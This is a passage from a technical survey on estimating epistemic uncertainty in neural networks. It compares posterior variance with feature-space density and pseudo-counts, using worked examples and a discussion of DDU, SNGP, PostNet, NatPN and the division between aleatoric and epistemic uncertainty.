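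A more exact statement uses the number of training points near x. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, proved that if the kernel depends only on distance and decreases with it, and m training points lie within distance ρ of x, then

V(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + σ²/m)

where k(0) is the prior variance. If k(0) and σ² are both 1 and k(ρ) is 0.9, the bound is 0.26 for ten neighbours and 0.20 for a hundred. Many close neighbours therefore guarantee a low variance. But a lack of close neighbours does not guarantee a high one, because under a wide kernel distant points are informative too. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023), a paper on control engineering, uses the relation in the other direction and builds a measure of data density from the posterior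 variance.

The strength of the relation depends on how smooth the learner expects the function to be. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, studied the leverage score, which measures how much an observation at a point influences the fit there. Some algebra shows that the posterior variance of a Gaussian process is σ²/n times the leverage score, when the regularisation strength in the leverage score is also σ²/n. They proved that for a standard family of kernels, and in the limit of weak regularisation, leverage is proportional to a negative power of the density p(x). Combining the two gives

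V(x) ≈ constant × (σ² / (n·p(x)))^(1 − d/(2s))

where d is the number of dimensions and s, which must be more than d/2, is the number of derivatives the prior expects the function to have. With d = 1 and s = 1, a tenfold increase in density lowers the variance by a factor of about 3.2. With a very smooth prior the factor is close to ten. The theorem is about the true density, and the error bound that Pauwels and colleagues give for a random sample is too loose to cover this choice of regularisation, so the combined formula is an approximation.

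A neural network can use the same idea by placing a Gaussian process on top of its features. Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and, like DDU, applies spectral normalisation to the earlier layers. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection with nearly the same compute as one network.

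Kernel regression comes closest to a derivation of density from regret. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical version, predicts the probability of a label at x by averaging the training labels, with weights that shrink with distance on a scale h. About N·h^d·p(x) of the N training points are close enough to count, so the noise term of neighbour averaging, σ²/k, becomes

τ²(x) ≈ C · σ²(x) / (N h^d p(x))

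where σ²(x) is the variance of the labels at x and C depends only on the shape of the weights. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, applied this to the features of a trained classifier. They assumed that a new input has the same label probabilities as it would have had in training, so that only the mix of inputs changes. For two classes, the regret under zero-one loss is then at most twice the error in the estimated probability. That error is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation τ(x), so its average size is √(2/π)·τ(x), and their epistemic score is 2√(2/π)·τ(x).

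The score estimates an upper bound on regret that may be loose. If the true probability is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.7, the bound is 0.4, but the zero-one regret is zero. The formula also leaves out the bias from neighbours with different label probabilities. A finite-sample analysis in the same paper includes a bound on this bias that grows as density falls. So both parts of the error increase at low density, as long as the label probabilities change smoothly.

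### A gap between two clusters

The way linear regression and local models treat a gap in the data is very different. Suppose a learner fits the line y = a + wx to a hundred training points, 50 at x = −1 and 50 at x = 1, and the noise variance is 1. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula for linear regression gives

V(x) = 0.01 · (1 + x²)

The variance is 0.02 at −1 and 1, where all the data are, and 0.01 at 0, where there are none. The average label in each group has a variance of 1/50, or 0.02. The fitted line passes through both averages, so its height at 0 is their mean. Because the two averages are independent, their mean has a variance of 0.01.

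A single Gaussian fitted to all the inputs agrees with the posterior because its density peaks at 0, but a density model with one component per cluster disagrees with it. If the inputs scatter around −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which hardly changes V, then 0 is ten standard deviations from both clusters. The log density at 0 is about 49 lower than at the centre of either cluster, so any ordinary cut-off would label it unknown. Poor density estimation does not explain this disagreement, because the two-component model describes the inputs much better than the single Gaussian does.

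But the two-component model is right about the gap if the relationship might be curved. Suppose the learner fits y = a + wx + vx² and gives v a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Since x² is 1 at every training point, the data determine a + v but not a or v separately. The variance becomes

V(x) = 0.01 · (1 + x²) + (1 − x²)²

which is still 0.02 at the data but 1.01 at x = 0. The length scale of a Gaussian process has the same effect. In the table, the Gaussian processes have an RBF kernel with a prior variance of 1.

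| Model fitted to the same 100 points | Variance at x = 0 | Variance at x = −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Line plus a curvature term | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 5 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The training inputs are the same in every row, so a given density score ranks the two places the same way each time, and that ranking is wrong in two of the rows. Whether a gap is unknown depends on how the function could behave inside it. Using density in place of posterior variance therefore requires a density model that suits the hypotheses under consideration, and the inputs alone don't determine which model that is.

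Park and Blei's work contains both cases. They fitted several common Bayesian neural networks to a toy regression problem with no training data around x = 0, and found that the uncertainty there was either collapsed or flat. They count this as a failure, which is reasonable for a flexible network that could bend in the gap. But the linear regression that motivates their requirement has its lowest variance at x = 0.

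### The matching density for a classifier

The last layer of a classifier is linear in the features, so with a fixed feature map the matching density again involves one shared Gaussian, but with unequal weights. In a two-class problem, the layer computes a score a + wᵀz and turns it into a probability. Under a flat prior and the usual Gaussian approximation to the posterior, each training example counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives it. The variance of the score at z is then

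V(z) ≈ (1/W) · (1 + M²(z))

where W is the sum of the weights and M is the Mahalanobis distance under the weighted mean and covariance. An example at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one at p = 0.999 has a weight of 0.001. The matching Gaussian therefore sits mostly on the ambiguous examples between the classes, while the per-class Gaussians of DDU sit on the typical examples of each class.

Per-class Gaussians come closer to matching a model that fits a separate regression within each cluster. But that model's variance at the centre of a cluster is σ² divided by the number of examples in it, however spread out they are, while the density at the centre depends on the spread. Suppose two classes have equally many examples and 512 features, and the features of one class have a 10% smaller standard deviation in every direction. Its log density at the centre is then higher by 512 × log(1/0.9),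 or about 54. A single cut-off on density would be much stricter with the more spread-out class, although the variance is the same at both centres.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) notes that a classifier with a Bayesian last layer can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features, and argues that it cannot forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse. In the straight-line example, the low variance at 0 is correct only if the relationship is known to be linear. Kotelevskii and colleagues use a more flexible density model than DDU. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, their score and DDU's gave similar results with 2,000 training points. With 200 points, DDU's scores became very rough and missed the unreliable area between the classes. They attribute such failures to DDU's assumption that each class is Gaussian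 in feature space, which may not hold when there are few labelled examples.

### Uncertainty about the feature map

All of these derivations treat the features as known. A trained network has learned them from the same limited data, and other feature maps might have fitted the data equally well. Let f stand for the feature map. The law of total variance splits the posterior variance of a prediction into

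V(x) = E_f[ variance at x given f ] + Var_f( average prediction at x given f )

The first term is the average of the last-layer variances. The second is the disagreement between feature maps, and a density fitted to the features of one network contains no information about that disagreement.

The two clusters at −1 and 1 show how large the second term can be. Suppose the learner does not know whether the right feature is x or x³. The two are equal at −1 and 1, so the data cannot distinguish them, and both give the same fitted slope, say 1. At x = 2, the first feature predicts a + 2 and the second a + 8. The variance there is 0.05 with x alone and 0.65 with x³ alone. If the learner considers the two features equally likely, the average of these variances is 0.35 and the disagreement between the predictions adds 9, for a total of 9.35. Treating x as the known feature therefore understates the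 variance at 2 by a factor of nearly 190. At x = 0 the two features are equal again, so the second term is zero.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real networks. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue that Bayesian last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the uncertainty that earlier layers contribute. Their correction uses the gradients of the network's output with respect to all of its parameters, which describe how the output would respond to small changes anywhere in the network. It projects these gradients onto the last-layer features, which keeps the compute needed for prediction low, and they prove that the resulting variance is never smaller than the ordinary last-layer variance. A correction of this kind covers only feature maps close to the trained one. *Uncertainty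 quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that SNGP, which is Bayesian only in its last layer, does not capture uncertainty between very different solutions.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. One of its tests trains a small network on three clusters of points and checks whether the variance is smallest near the data and grows with distance. Bayesian treatments of the last layer and of the whole network both passed, as did SNGP. The test checks the shape of the variance but not its size. In the example with x and x³, the last-layer variance also grows with distance from the data, but it is still far too small at x = 2.

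A method can also produce a variance that resembles Bayesian uncertainty without representing any doubt about the function. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) freezes a network's weights and replaces its activation functions, the fixed nonlinear steps between layers, with Gaussian processes. The mean of each process equals the original activation function, so the network's predictions do not change. The variance grows as the inputs to the activations move away from stored values from the training data. This variance does not represent uncertainty about the activation function, because the designer chose that function. It is a useful measure of unfamiliarity, but it is closer to a density score than to a posterior over what the network might have learned.

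### Label noise

In all of these models, the noise is in the numerator of the variance, but the density does not depend on it. This difference is hidden in linear regression, where the noise is assumed to be the same everywhere. Suppose that in the example with two clusters, the labels have a noise variance of 9 at −1 and 1 at 1. The fitted line still passes through the average label of each cluster, so the line's variance is 9/50, or 0.18, at −1 and 1/50, or 0.02, at 1. Both clusters have 50 points and the same density, but the learner's variance for the function is nine times larger at −1.

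The kernel regression formula suggests fixing this by dividing an estimate of the label variance by the density. DDU already computes softmax entropy and feature density, which are close to these two quantities, but it ranks unfamiliar inputs by density alone. Two unfamiliar inputs at the same density therefore get the same epistemic score, even if one is in a region of clean labels and the other is in a region of noisy labels.

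The repair can fail when the nearest training examples all have the same label. Kotelevskii and colleagues estimate the label variance from these examples as p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the estimated probability of a class, so identical labels give an estimate of zero. Taken literally, the formula then gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero however low the density is. A Bayesian table avoids this because its prior allows for labels it has not yet seen. After ten identical labels its variance is still 0.0059, and with no labels it equals the prior variance.

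### Stretching the coordinates

The dependence of density on the choice of coordinates has an exact form. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the transformed data at f(x) is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f and |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises its density. A fixed posterior over functions does not change in this way. Any function g of the old coordinates is also a function of the new ones and gives the same prediction for the same input, so the variance at that input stays the same.

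Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, if a dataset has positive density everywhere, an invertible map can give every point any chosen positive density, subject to mild conditions. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any typical point and any outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a network's features followed a standard Gaussian perfectly, the points at its centre would not necessarily be ordinary inputs.

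They illustrate the problem with an image of mostly near-black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but the two groups have the same density because the white pixels fill a region of colour space a thousand times smaller than the near-black ones do. A density cut-off would flag only the pixels of one dark shade of grey, which a person would hardly notice.

Multiplying the feature vectors by an invertible matrix shifts every log density by the same constant and leaves the Mahalanobis distances unchanged, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. Only stretching that varies across the feature space can reorder the inputs, and a small amount is enough. A map on a 512-dimensional feature space that never changes a short distance by more than 10% can still change the log density by about 50 in either direction. Spectral normalisation and residual connections are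 meant to roughly preserve distances, but in a space this large that is not enough to roughly preserve densities.

One argument for density is that learned features are not arbitrary coordinates, because training shapes them to predict the label. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the problem can persist even when a representation contains only relevant information, because a map can still stretch each meaningful variable separately. But they construct such maps deliberately, and do not show that trained networks distort densities this badly.

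Bayesian methods also depend somewhat on the choice of coordinates. A learner who starts again with a linear model in the new coordinates will get a different posterior, because a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones. But the choice is then part of an explicit assumption about the function, and the labels can provide evidence for or against it, whereas a density model fitted to the features gets no feedback from the labels. Le Lan and Dinh prefer to score inputs by a density ratio, which is the same in all coordinates but requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

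### Bayesian networks far from the data

Practical Bayesian networks often give unreliable uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which weakens the case against density. Ulmer and Cinà explain one reason in *Know Your Limits* (2021). Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so they are made of finitely many linear pieces. If one input variable grows without limit, the input eventually stays within one unbounded piece. There, each class score changes linearly and goes to plus or minus infinity, as long as it depends on that variable. The softmax probabilities approach fixed values, and under one more mild condition, the probability of one class approaches 1.

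Ensembles and variational Bayesian networks, which sample parameters from an approximate posterior, have the same limitation. Far from the data, each member settles on one class, so the mutual information of a five-member ensemble depends only on how the members vote. It is zero if all five settle on the same class and 0.67 nats if they split three to two, no matter how much further the input moves. DDU's Gaussian log density can keep falling, at least if the features move away from the training features along with the input.

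Better approximations to the posterior would not solve this. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and so allow exact Bayesian inference. For ReLU networks, the variance did not follow the data. The prior variance differs across inputs and the kernel does not behave like a function of distance, so the analogy with density estimation fails. Finite networks, whose posterior they sampled with a much more accurate method than usual, behaved similarly. When they trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to separate pairs of handwritten digits, one ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than one image of clothing. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning and D'Angelo (2021) tested data arranged in two concentric rings and found that only the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty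 at the centre and between the rings.

These results are a good reason not to treat Bayesian networks as the standard that density has to meet, but they do not show that density measures epistemic uncertainty. A ReLU network's posterior is calculated correctly from a prior that nobody chose for its behaviour far from the data. Where that prior is wrong, variance can be low while regret is high, and density has the advantage of not depending on the prior.

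This is a disadvantage when the prior is right. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a learner with only two hypotheses, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled one out, no uncertainty is left anywhere, even at inputs unlike any in the training set. They also fitted two Gaussian processes to data from a periodic function, one with an RBF kernel and one whose kernel allows only periodic functions. The periodic model stayed confident outside the range of the data, which makes it useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But it had the lower mean squared error on held-out test data (0.014 against 0.029) and gave the observed labels a higher probability. Its low variance outside the training range was justified because the pattern continued there, whereas a density score would have marked all of those inputs as unknown.

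## Reading density as a count of observations

A density does not reflect how many examples produced it. Multiplying it by the number of examples gives what is usually called a pseudo-count, an equivalent number of past observations. Some methods use the pseudo-count in Bayes' rule as if the learner had really made those observations. This is attractive because the count largely determines the posterior variance in a lookup table, but the argument holds only to the extent that a pseudo-count resembles a real count.

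### Counting visits to states that never repeat

The idea of reading density as a count comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. One way to make the agent explore is to add a bonus to the reward of each state, proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to that state. This bonus is useless in a video game, because nearly every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail and so has N = 0. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) looked for a count that would be high for a new screen resembling many old ones.

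They start from any density model that gives each state x a probability ρ after some number of observations. Let ρ′ be the probability that the same model would give x after one more visit to x. With real counts, these are N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues keep the two equations but treat the count and the total as unknowns:

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The left equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the right one and solving for the count gives

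N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Two models can assign a state the same density and still give counts that differ about tenfold. Suppose a state has had 2 of 100 visits and the model simply records frequencies. Then ρ is 0.02, one more visit raises it to ρ′ = 3/101, and N̂ is exactly 2. If a different model also starts at 0.02 but rises only to 0.021 after that visit, N̂ is about 20, because the visit changes its density about as much as it would change the recorded frequency of a state with 20 of 1,000 visits.

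Bellemare and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking, for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the real count. But the pseudo-counts were a fraction of the real counts, which were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. The ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two positions also differed from the ratio between the real counts.

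*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proves that the ratio of pseudo-count to real count settles down only if the model learns at the right speed as well as the right distribution. In one example, the model moves its probabilities a fraction n^(−2/3) of the way towards the nth observation, where an ordinary average would move them 1/n of the way. The model converges to the correct distribution, but after a million observations, a state with probability 0.01 has 10,000 real visits and a pseudo-count of about 100. If the fraction is instead fixed at 0.001, the state's pseudo-count stays near 10 however many observations follow. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which tried a neural network as the density model, notes that the theory needs a learning rate that decays over time.

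These distortions did not matter much for exploration. A wrong count here makes the agent spend too much or too little time somewhere, and further visits can correct it. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, the agent with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to move through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Bellemare and colleagues also prove that, for a density model that averages over several candidate models, the information gained from one more visit is at most 1/N̂. This information is only about which states occur and how often. So when the pseudo-count is high, the density model would learn little from another visit about where the agent goes, but the agent may still not know the reward there.

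Martin and colleagues (2017) addressed part of this in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* by counting in the feature space the agent uses to predict future reward. They reasoned that two states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine value. Their density model multiplies together a separate frequency for each feature. In their example, the agent has seen the feature vector (0, 1, 0) three times and nothing else. The model gives the unseen vector (1, 1, 0) a probability of about 0.1 and the unseen (1, 0, 1) about 0.002. Multiplying by the three observations gives pseudo-counts of 0.29 and 0.006, although both real counts are zero. The formula of Bellemare and colleagues gives the nearer vector, (1, 1, 0), a pseudo-count of 0.49.

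### From pseudo-counts to class probabilities

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, used pseudo-counts to express how much a classifier knows. Their network, PostNet, outputs a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. They use the Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two classes. It has one positive parameter α_c per class, which acts like a number of observations of that class. PostNet computes the parameters in four steps:

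1. An encoder network maps the input x to a feature vector z with few dimensions, six by default.
2. For each class c, a normalising flow gives the density p(z | c). A flow is an invertible function that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a complicated one, and it keeps track of how much it stretches the space so that the density still totals one.
3. Multiplying by N_c, the number of training examples in the class, gives the evidence β_c = N_c · p(z | c).
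4. The evidence is added to a flat prior: α_c = 1 + β_c.

Training adjusts the encoder and the flows together. Earlier networks that output a Dirichlet distribution directly could give any amount of evidence to inputs far from the data. In PostNet, the total evidence over the feature space equals the number of training examples, which Charpentier and colleagues call a certainty budget, so raising the evidence near the training examples lowers it elsewhere.

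Suppose classes A and B have 500 training examples each. At a sparse point z, the flows give a density of 0.0036 for A and 0.0004 for B. Multiplying each density by 500 gives evidence of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, or 2 pseudo-observations in total. At a point where both densities are a hundred times higher, the total is 200. The table shows how the evidence at each point changes the uniform prior.

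| Pseudo-observations | Dirichlet parameters | Mean probability of A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.8 and 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 181 and 21 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

At both points, 90% of the evidence is for A, but one point has 2 pseudo-observations and the other has 200. With 2, the prior still pulls the prediction towards one half, and the probability is poorly known. With 200, the prior has almost no effect. The posterior variance has an advantage over density alone because it also depends on how mixed the labels are. Because the prior is flat, the variance does not drop to zero when all the nearby labels agree.

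Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified the design and extended it beyond classification. Their network, NatPN, fits a single flow to all classes together and multiplies its density by a budget N_H:

n = N_H · p(z)

A separate linear layer predicts the label distribution χ from z. The posterior is then a weighted average of the prior and this prediction:

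χ_post = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n)

and it counts as resting on n_prior + n observations. For classification, the prior has equal class probabilities and a weight equal to the number of classes. The same formula works for any label distribution with a conjugate prior, one whose mathematical form survives the update, which includes the normal distribution for measurements and the Poisson distribution for counts such as hourly bike rentals.

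If NatPN's encoder uses ReLU activations and meets a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor is guaranteed to drive the evidence to zero and return the prediction to the prior. An ordinary ReLU classifier usually becomes certain of one class in the same situation. The guarantee only describes what happens as inputs move infinitely far away, so it doesn't cover most unfamiliar inputs. In tests, NatPN did better than a five-network ensemble on extreme inputs but worse on ordinary ones. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house-number images left in their raw pixel range of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, NatPN's evidence scored 94.9 on a ranking measure where 100 is perfect, against 89.2 for the ensemble's variance. On the same images in the normal range, NatPN scored 77.8 and the ensemble 82.5.

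### What a real count has that a pseudo-count assumes

Ten observations of the same entry in a lookup table are ten independent labels drawn from the same unknown distribution. Feature vectors in a continuous space almost never coincide, so a pseudo-count has to rely on the labels of nearby examples. The expected number of training examples within a small volume v around z is about N · p(z) · v. PostNet leaves out v, which is the same as setting it to 1. Its evidence is therefore an estimate of how many examples lie within one unit of volume around z, and the Dirichlet update treats their labels as if they all came from the same distribution.

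Reading density as a count of observations can go wrong near a class boundary. Suppose the 200 examples in the unit volume are half A and half B, but the input is A with probability 0.9 because it lies towards the A side. The Dirichlet distribution gives the probability of A a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0012. The squared error of the mean is 0.16, about 130 times the variance. This error is the bias term in the formula for averaging over neighbours, and a larger pseudo-count does not reduce it. Training the encoder jointly probably helps, since it tends to separate examples with different labels.

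The observations may also not be independent. If someone accidentally copies every training example ten times, the density does not change, but every pseudo-count in PostNet becomes ten times larger, even though the copies add no information. Where the evidence was already large and the labels are mixed, the variance falls about tenfold, and it can fall much further where nearly all the evidence is for one class. A Bayesian learner that treated the copies as independent would make the same mistake, so the problem is not specific to densities. Datasets of video frames contain many near-copies, so the number of images in them overstates the number of independent observations.

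The scale of the density matters much more for a count than for a ranking. Halving every feature in a 16-dimensional space multiplies every density by 2^16, or 65,536. This leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged but multiplies every pseudo-count by the same factor, even though the network makes exactly the same predictions if its last-layer weights are doubled to compensate.

In many dimensions the raw product is also usually far too small. The average density of a standard Gaussian at its own samples is 1/(4π)^(H/2), where H is the number of dimensions. With 16 dimensions and the 48,000 MNIST images that NatPN trained on, the average evidence would be less than one ten-thousandth of an observation. The problem is worse in larger feature spaces. Mukhoti and colleagues reported an average log density of −325 for CIFAR-10 test images under the Gaussians of DDU. Multiplying that density by 50,000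 training examples gives less than 10^(−130) observations, which would mean that the classifier had no evidence about ordinary test images.

PostNet avoids this partly by rescaling each feature to a standard range. When Charpentier and colleagues fitted the flows to an already trained encoder, accuracy on a dataset of electric-motor measurements was 15% without the rescaling and 98% with it. They think rescaling helps place the feature vectors where the flows have non-zero density.

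### The evidence budget

In NatPN, the budget is a setting to tune. Charpentier and colleagues compared a budget of 1, a budget equal to the number of training examples, and three budgets that grow exponentially with the number of feature dimensions. The table shows some of their results for MNIST digits with four features and a simple flow. Detection measures how well the evidence separates the digits from Japanese characters, with 100 being perfect.

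| Budget | Accuracy (%) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 87.7 |
| About 7 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| About 55 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| About 158 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| 48,000 (the training set) | 99.3 | 67.8 |

The uniform prior pulls all class probabilities equally towards one tenth, so it can't by itself change which class is most probable. The low accuracy at small budgets probably comes from training, where the labels have little influence when there is little evidence. The trade-off is not inevitable, since a more flexible flow gave 98.8% accuracy and a detection score of 97.9 at the largest budget. With 16 features, even a budget of 1 gave over 99% accuracy, perhaps because an encoder with more dimensions can more easily raise the density by squeezing its features together.

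Charpentier and colleagues found the exponential budgets the most stable and chose among them by a search. For 16 features, these range from about 3,000 to about 620 million. The final evidence will not differ by the same factor, because training adapts the features to the budget. Still, none of these budgets is an estimate of how many observations the learner has made.

If the network's features and flow are fixed, multiplying the budget by 10 raises the number of pseudo-observations in the two-class example from 2 to 20 at the sparse point and from 200 to 2,000 at the dense one. The standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.07 at the sparse point and from 0.02 to 0.007 at the dense one. A rule that declines to answer when the standard deviation is above 0.1 would therefore decline the sparse input under the smaller budget but answer it under the larger one.

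The budget can also change which of two inputs is more uncertain. Suppose one input has 4 pseudo-observations, 99% of them for A, and another has 10, split evenly. The variances are 0.0205 and 0.0192, so the first input is slightly more uncertain. With ten times the budget, the variances are 0.0007 and 0.0024, so the second input's variance is more than three times the first's.

Most of the tests in the two papers could not have detected a badly scaled count. The detection scores rank inputs by total evidence, and multiplying all the evidence by 10 does not change the ranking. The test on corrupted images divides the average evidence on corrupted images by the average on clean or mildly corrupted ones, so the budget at least approximately cancels. The budget does affect the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, because it sets the weight of the prior, but measuring that accuracy does not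 check whether the Dirichlet distribution has the right width. The good detection scores are therefore evidence for the density model and the features, but provide little evidence about whether 200 pseudo-observations are equivalent to 200 real ones.

### Knowing the answer where the count is zero

A learner can also generalize correctly to an input unlike any in its training data. Density in feature space captures some of these cases. Suppose a network learns to tell even numbers from odd ones and its features keep only the last digit. A seven-digit number absent from the training data then has the same features as hundreds of training examples, so its pseudo-count is rightly high.

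Other rules let observations of some inputs inform the estimate for another without treating the inputs as the same. Suppose a farmer knows that fertiliser and irrigation each add a fixed amount to a field's yield, though not how much, and that yields vary randomly with variance σ². The data contain 100 fields with fertiliser only, 100 with irrigation only and 100 with neither. The estimate for a field with both is the average of the fertilised fields, plus the average of the irrigated fields, minus the average of the untreated ones. Its variance is 3σ²/100, about what 33 direct observations of fields with both treatments would give, although the data contain none.

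Martin and colleagues' feature-space count is not zero here, because it multiplies the frequencies of the two features. The simplest version uses plain frequencies, so the count is the total number of fields times the share with fertiliser times the share with irrigation. The table compares this count with the number of direct observations that would give the same variance as the farmer's estimate.

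| Untreated fields | Fields with both | Equivalent direct observations | Feature-space pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 47.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 47.6 | 8.3 |

As the number of untreated fields grows, the farmer's estimate becomes more precise, but the pseudo-count falls because fertiliser and irrigation both become rarer. The agreement in the middle row is a coincidence. The pseudo-count shares information between inputs according to how the features are distributed. But the farmer's knowledge depends on how the features combine to produce the yield, which no density model of the inputs contains.

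### The case for counting

The best argument for counting is that it does not rely on the rule that the two effects add up. The farmer's estimate does, so it could be badly wrong if fertiliser works much better on irrigated land, and no field in the data would show the error. A flow that put almost no density on the combination would give almost no evidence there, so the prediction would stay close to the prior. This is safer when the learner isn't sure which rule holds, but it leaves some unnecessary uncertainty where the rule does hold.

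Treating density as a count also makes predictions respond correctly to more data, at least in PostNet. Charpentier and colleagues show that, with the encoder and flows held fixed, the prediction approaches the class probabilities implied by the flows as the number of examples grows, and equals the flat prior when there are none. Density alone has neither property. NatPN loses part of this advantage when its budget depends only on the number of features, because a larger training set then adds evidence only if it changes the fitted density or the features.

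This caution applies only where the density is low. In a crowded region with mixed labels, such as the class boundary, a pseudo-count can make the posterior much too narrow, and an inflated budget does the same everywhere. The guarantee for distant inputs also doesn't ensure good performance on realistic ones. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, PostNet did worse than an ordinary single network at selective prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and was among the worst methods at detecting images from very different datasets.

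## Objections to dividing uncertainty in two and to learning it from single labels

Researchers who use feature density as an epistemic score accept that a prediction's uncertainty has two parts, one that more knowledge would remove and one that it would not. Some critics dispute this division. Others accept it but argue that a network cannot learn to estimate the removable part from ordinary training data, in which each input has one label. Only some of these objections apply to feature density.

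### Reducible by whom

Machine learning researchers took the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty from risk analysis and reliability engineering. In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), the structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen made the division depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also pointed out that epistemic uncertainty can make separate events dependent. For example, if nobody knows how strong a batch of concrete is, the beams cast from it will tend to be all strong or all weak.

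Suppose a learner predicts from a photograph of a seed packet whether a seed in it will germinate. Each packet holds one of two equally common kinds of seed. Kind A germinates with probability 0.9 and kind B with probability 0.1. If the photographs are too coarse to distinguish the kinds, the best prediction is 0.5 and the variance of the outcome is 0.25, however many coarse photographs the learner collects. If a sharper camera lets the learner distinguish them, the variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the germination probability between the two kinds. That 0.16 is aleatoric for a learner who will only ever have the coarse camera and epistemic for one who could buy the sharper one.

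Like the coarse camera, a feature map can remove the difference between the two kinds. If it gives both the same features, the softmax layer will correctly learn a probability of 0.5, and DDU will report high aleatoric uncertainty and, if such photographs are common, low epistemic uncertainty. This is right if the feature map is fixed, but wrong if the photographs do show the difference and a better network would have kept it.

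Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers want to measure. They define a learner's uncertainty as the loss it expects from its best action, given its beliefs about the outcome and a loss for each action it could take. The reducible part is how far that loss would fall if the learner had more data. Suppose a gardener has to decide whether to sow a packet. If sowing costs so little that even kind B is worth sowing, the sharper camera is worth nothing, although it still lowers the variance by 0.16. If sowing kind B would waste a greenhouse for a season, the same photograph is worth a lot, but a density score would be the same in both cases.

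Other critics keep the division but object to the usual way of measuring it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information lacks properties that an epistemic measure should have. For example, such a measure should be highest for a learner who knows nothing. But mutual information is only 0.19 nats for a learner who considers every germination probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, compared with 0.69 nats for a learner who is sure that the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1 and finds both equally likely. Both learners have a total uncertainty of 0.69 nats, so the ignorant learner's other 0.50 nats count as aleatoric, even though this learner has no idea how noisy the outcome is.

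They also argue that the measure should not change if all the plausible probabilities shift by the same amount. Mutual information is 0.020 nats for two equally plausible probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.075 nats when both are lowered by 0.4, to 0 and 0.2.

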